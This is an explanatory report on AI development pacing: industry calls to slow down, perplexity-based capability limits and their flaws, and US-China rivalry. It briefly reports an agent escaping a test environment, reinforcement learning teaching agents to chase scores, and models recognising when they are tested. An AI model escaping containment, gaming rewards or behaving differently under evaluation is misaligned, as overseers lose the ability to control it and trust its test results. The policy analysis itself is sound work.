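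Enmity between developers would fall a lot if anyone with a good model could share in the benefits. It would fall much less if AI systems were doing the research and the owner of the most chips could run far more of them than its rivals. In that case, open weights would narrow the leader's lead without removing the reward for winning. Openness is therefore most likely to ease competition when gains level off, and most likely to intensify it when gains compound and chips are scarce.

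A long lead gives a developer the chance to be careful, but a company that believes its lead will compound might spend the extra months extending it. Releasing models openly probably has little effect on the race between the leaders at present, because companies mostly publish models that are months behind, and the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic are already close to each other.

### The calls to slow down

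In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow AI development, because capabilities could outpace researchers' ability to understand and control AI systems. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Anthropic said it would slow down or pause temporarily if its global competitors verifiably did the same, the Los Angeles Times reports. OpenAI said it did not yet know how to reach fully automated self-improvement safely, but it kept that as a goal because an automated AI researcher could also do safety research.

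The call met immediate resistance. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, a discussion recorded that month, participants noted that President Trump had dismissed the call as a conspiracy, and Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier well enough to pace it.

Both companies then slowed some of their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would postpone pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Smaller research projects continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown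 in AI Development* (2026).

Tech Trenches points out that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because they never saw the original schedule and won't see when training starts. Anthropic also kept releasing products. But it had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a training run by more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The delay is probably real, although nobody outside the company can say how much it slowed progress.

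Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use the model to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days from every frontier developer. If developers had to wait 90 days before using each model to help build the next, self-improvement could go through at most about four cycles a year, however fast the research went. Developers could still use older models in the meantime, so progress would slow but not stop. Someone would also have to decide which work counts as safety research, as Anthropic does under its own rule.

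A few hours after Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a different proposal. They want developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to raise those limits as safety methods improve and people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman don't say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

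Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports OpenAI's argument that shared standards would keep cautious developers from falling behind less careful ones, and its wish for many companies to succeed rather than a single winner. If models converge, a company gains little by breaking an agreement on such standards. If a lead compounds, a company that secretly keeps going while its rivals wait could win everything. An agreement is therefore hardest to keep when it would be most useful, and it would need independent inspection.

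### What perplexity measures

Altman and Brockman suggest setting the limits mainly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text (lower is better). If a model gives the correct next token a probability of 50% every time, its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. At 25%, its perplexity is 4. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, which is about 0.69 for a perplexity of 2.

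OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that other training methods mostly draw out abilities that a model acquires by learning to predict data. On OpenAI's own test set, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. Major new abilities in mathematics and hacking appeared below 0.8. Pachocki expects more surprises between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be.

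The loss has recently been falling much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate but less than five months at the new one, so developers could reach a limit before agreeing on what to do there. OpenAI attributes the faster fall mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

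Perplexity scores are difficult to compare between companies because OpenAI's test set comes from its private codebase and companies divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. A developer could also stay within a limit on the score by training less on text that resembles the test while improving the model in other ways. An inspector would therefore need access to the raw model and a common set of fresh text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers the scores useful for tracking progress within one family of models, even if nobody can compare them between companies yet.

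### Would a limit on perplexity work?

If researchers found better pretraining methods, a perplexity limit would reflect the improvement, because perplexity measures the result rather than the method. A limit on training compute could fail to reflect it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, so a compute limit at that level would not have applied to them.

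But a developer waiting at a perplexity limit could keep using AI for research. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists this among Anthropic's objections. Suppose a company stops at 0.75 for six months while its methods and chips keep improving at the 2026 rate. Once the limit was relaxed, its next model could reach about 0.67, skipping the whole range where Pachocki expects new abilities. A series of closely spaced limits would prevent such a jump if people had time to study the model at each one, but the company could still develop better methods while it waited.

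The limit works much worse if the gains come from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't change the loss that the limit measures. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the comparison he made, using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

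| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. If the industry had adopted a limit just below GPT-4's loss in 2023, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without crossing it. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index of general capability has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024, roughly when developers began to rely more on reasoning models and reinforcement learning.

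In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much a limit might still slow progress. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, a frontier that gains 18 points a year would still gain about 9 under a fixed limit. The real slowdown could be smaller, because developers would move money and researchers into post-training. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models.

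Kaplan also worries about how that shift would affect safety. Badly designed reinforcement learning can teach an agent to chase a score instead of doing what people want. In Anthropic's automated tests, larger pretrained models misbehaved less, with misalignment scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. A limit that encouraged companies to put more reinforcement learning into weaker base models could therefore make the resulting models less safe. This evidence is not very strong because, as Kaplan acknowledges, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

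Pachocki had already listed the omission of gains outside pretraining as a weakness, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, so the two companies disagree less than their posts might suggest. Kaplan would combine measures including capability scores for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and data on how much AI speeds up research. He also favours outside auditors inside the companies and a wait before developers use a new model to build its successor. The combined measures would cover gains from both automation and reinforcement learning, but they would be harder to turn into a rule because companies could argue about how to weigh conflicting results.

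### Rivalry between states

A lead that is tolerable between companies can be dangerous between states. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberwarfare. A rival that expected this might threaten or attack before the lead became decisive. If the rival thinks it can disable the leader's data centres now but not in a year, waiting becomes riskier every month, even if it would much rather avoid a conflict.

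Chan and colleagues also give reasons why a lead might not become decisive. Technology spreads, and some new capabilities help defenders more than attackers. AI may become superhuman in narrow areas long before it does so generally, which would give other states time to respond. A military advantage can also require experiments, special materials and new supply chains, and AI can't speed these up as much as it can speed up software development.

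These checks are weakest in cyberwarfare, where an attacker can use new software almost immediately. Defenders can also use AI to work quickly, but they need a comparable model, which a state that is behind may not have. A government might also attack because it is convinced that its rival's lead will compound, even if progress would have levelled off.

Fear of losing to China is also an argument against an American slowdown. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the US could slow down without losing its lead, because Chinese developers progress partly by following American ones. It estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't distil American models, copy proven methods or otherwise follow the leaders. If American developers held back releases for six months, Chinese developers would have six months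 less progress to learn from.

Limits on American compute would shrink the lead more, but might not eliminate it. Halving the compute of a training run lowers a model's ECI score by about 4.5 points, or roughly three months of progress at 17 points a year. That would leave about half of the estimated lead. But this calculation covers only a single cut. The lead could disappear if American compute grew more slowly for years, or if developers had to stop using AI for research just as the gains began to compound.

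Holding back releases would protect the American lead better than cutting compute, but China would know less about what American developers had. Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is usually safer when teams know less about each other's capabilities, but their model leaves out attacks between teams, which governments can carry out. A government that can't see its rival's best models may overestimate how far behind it is.
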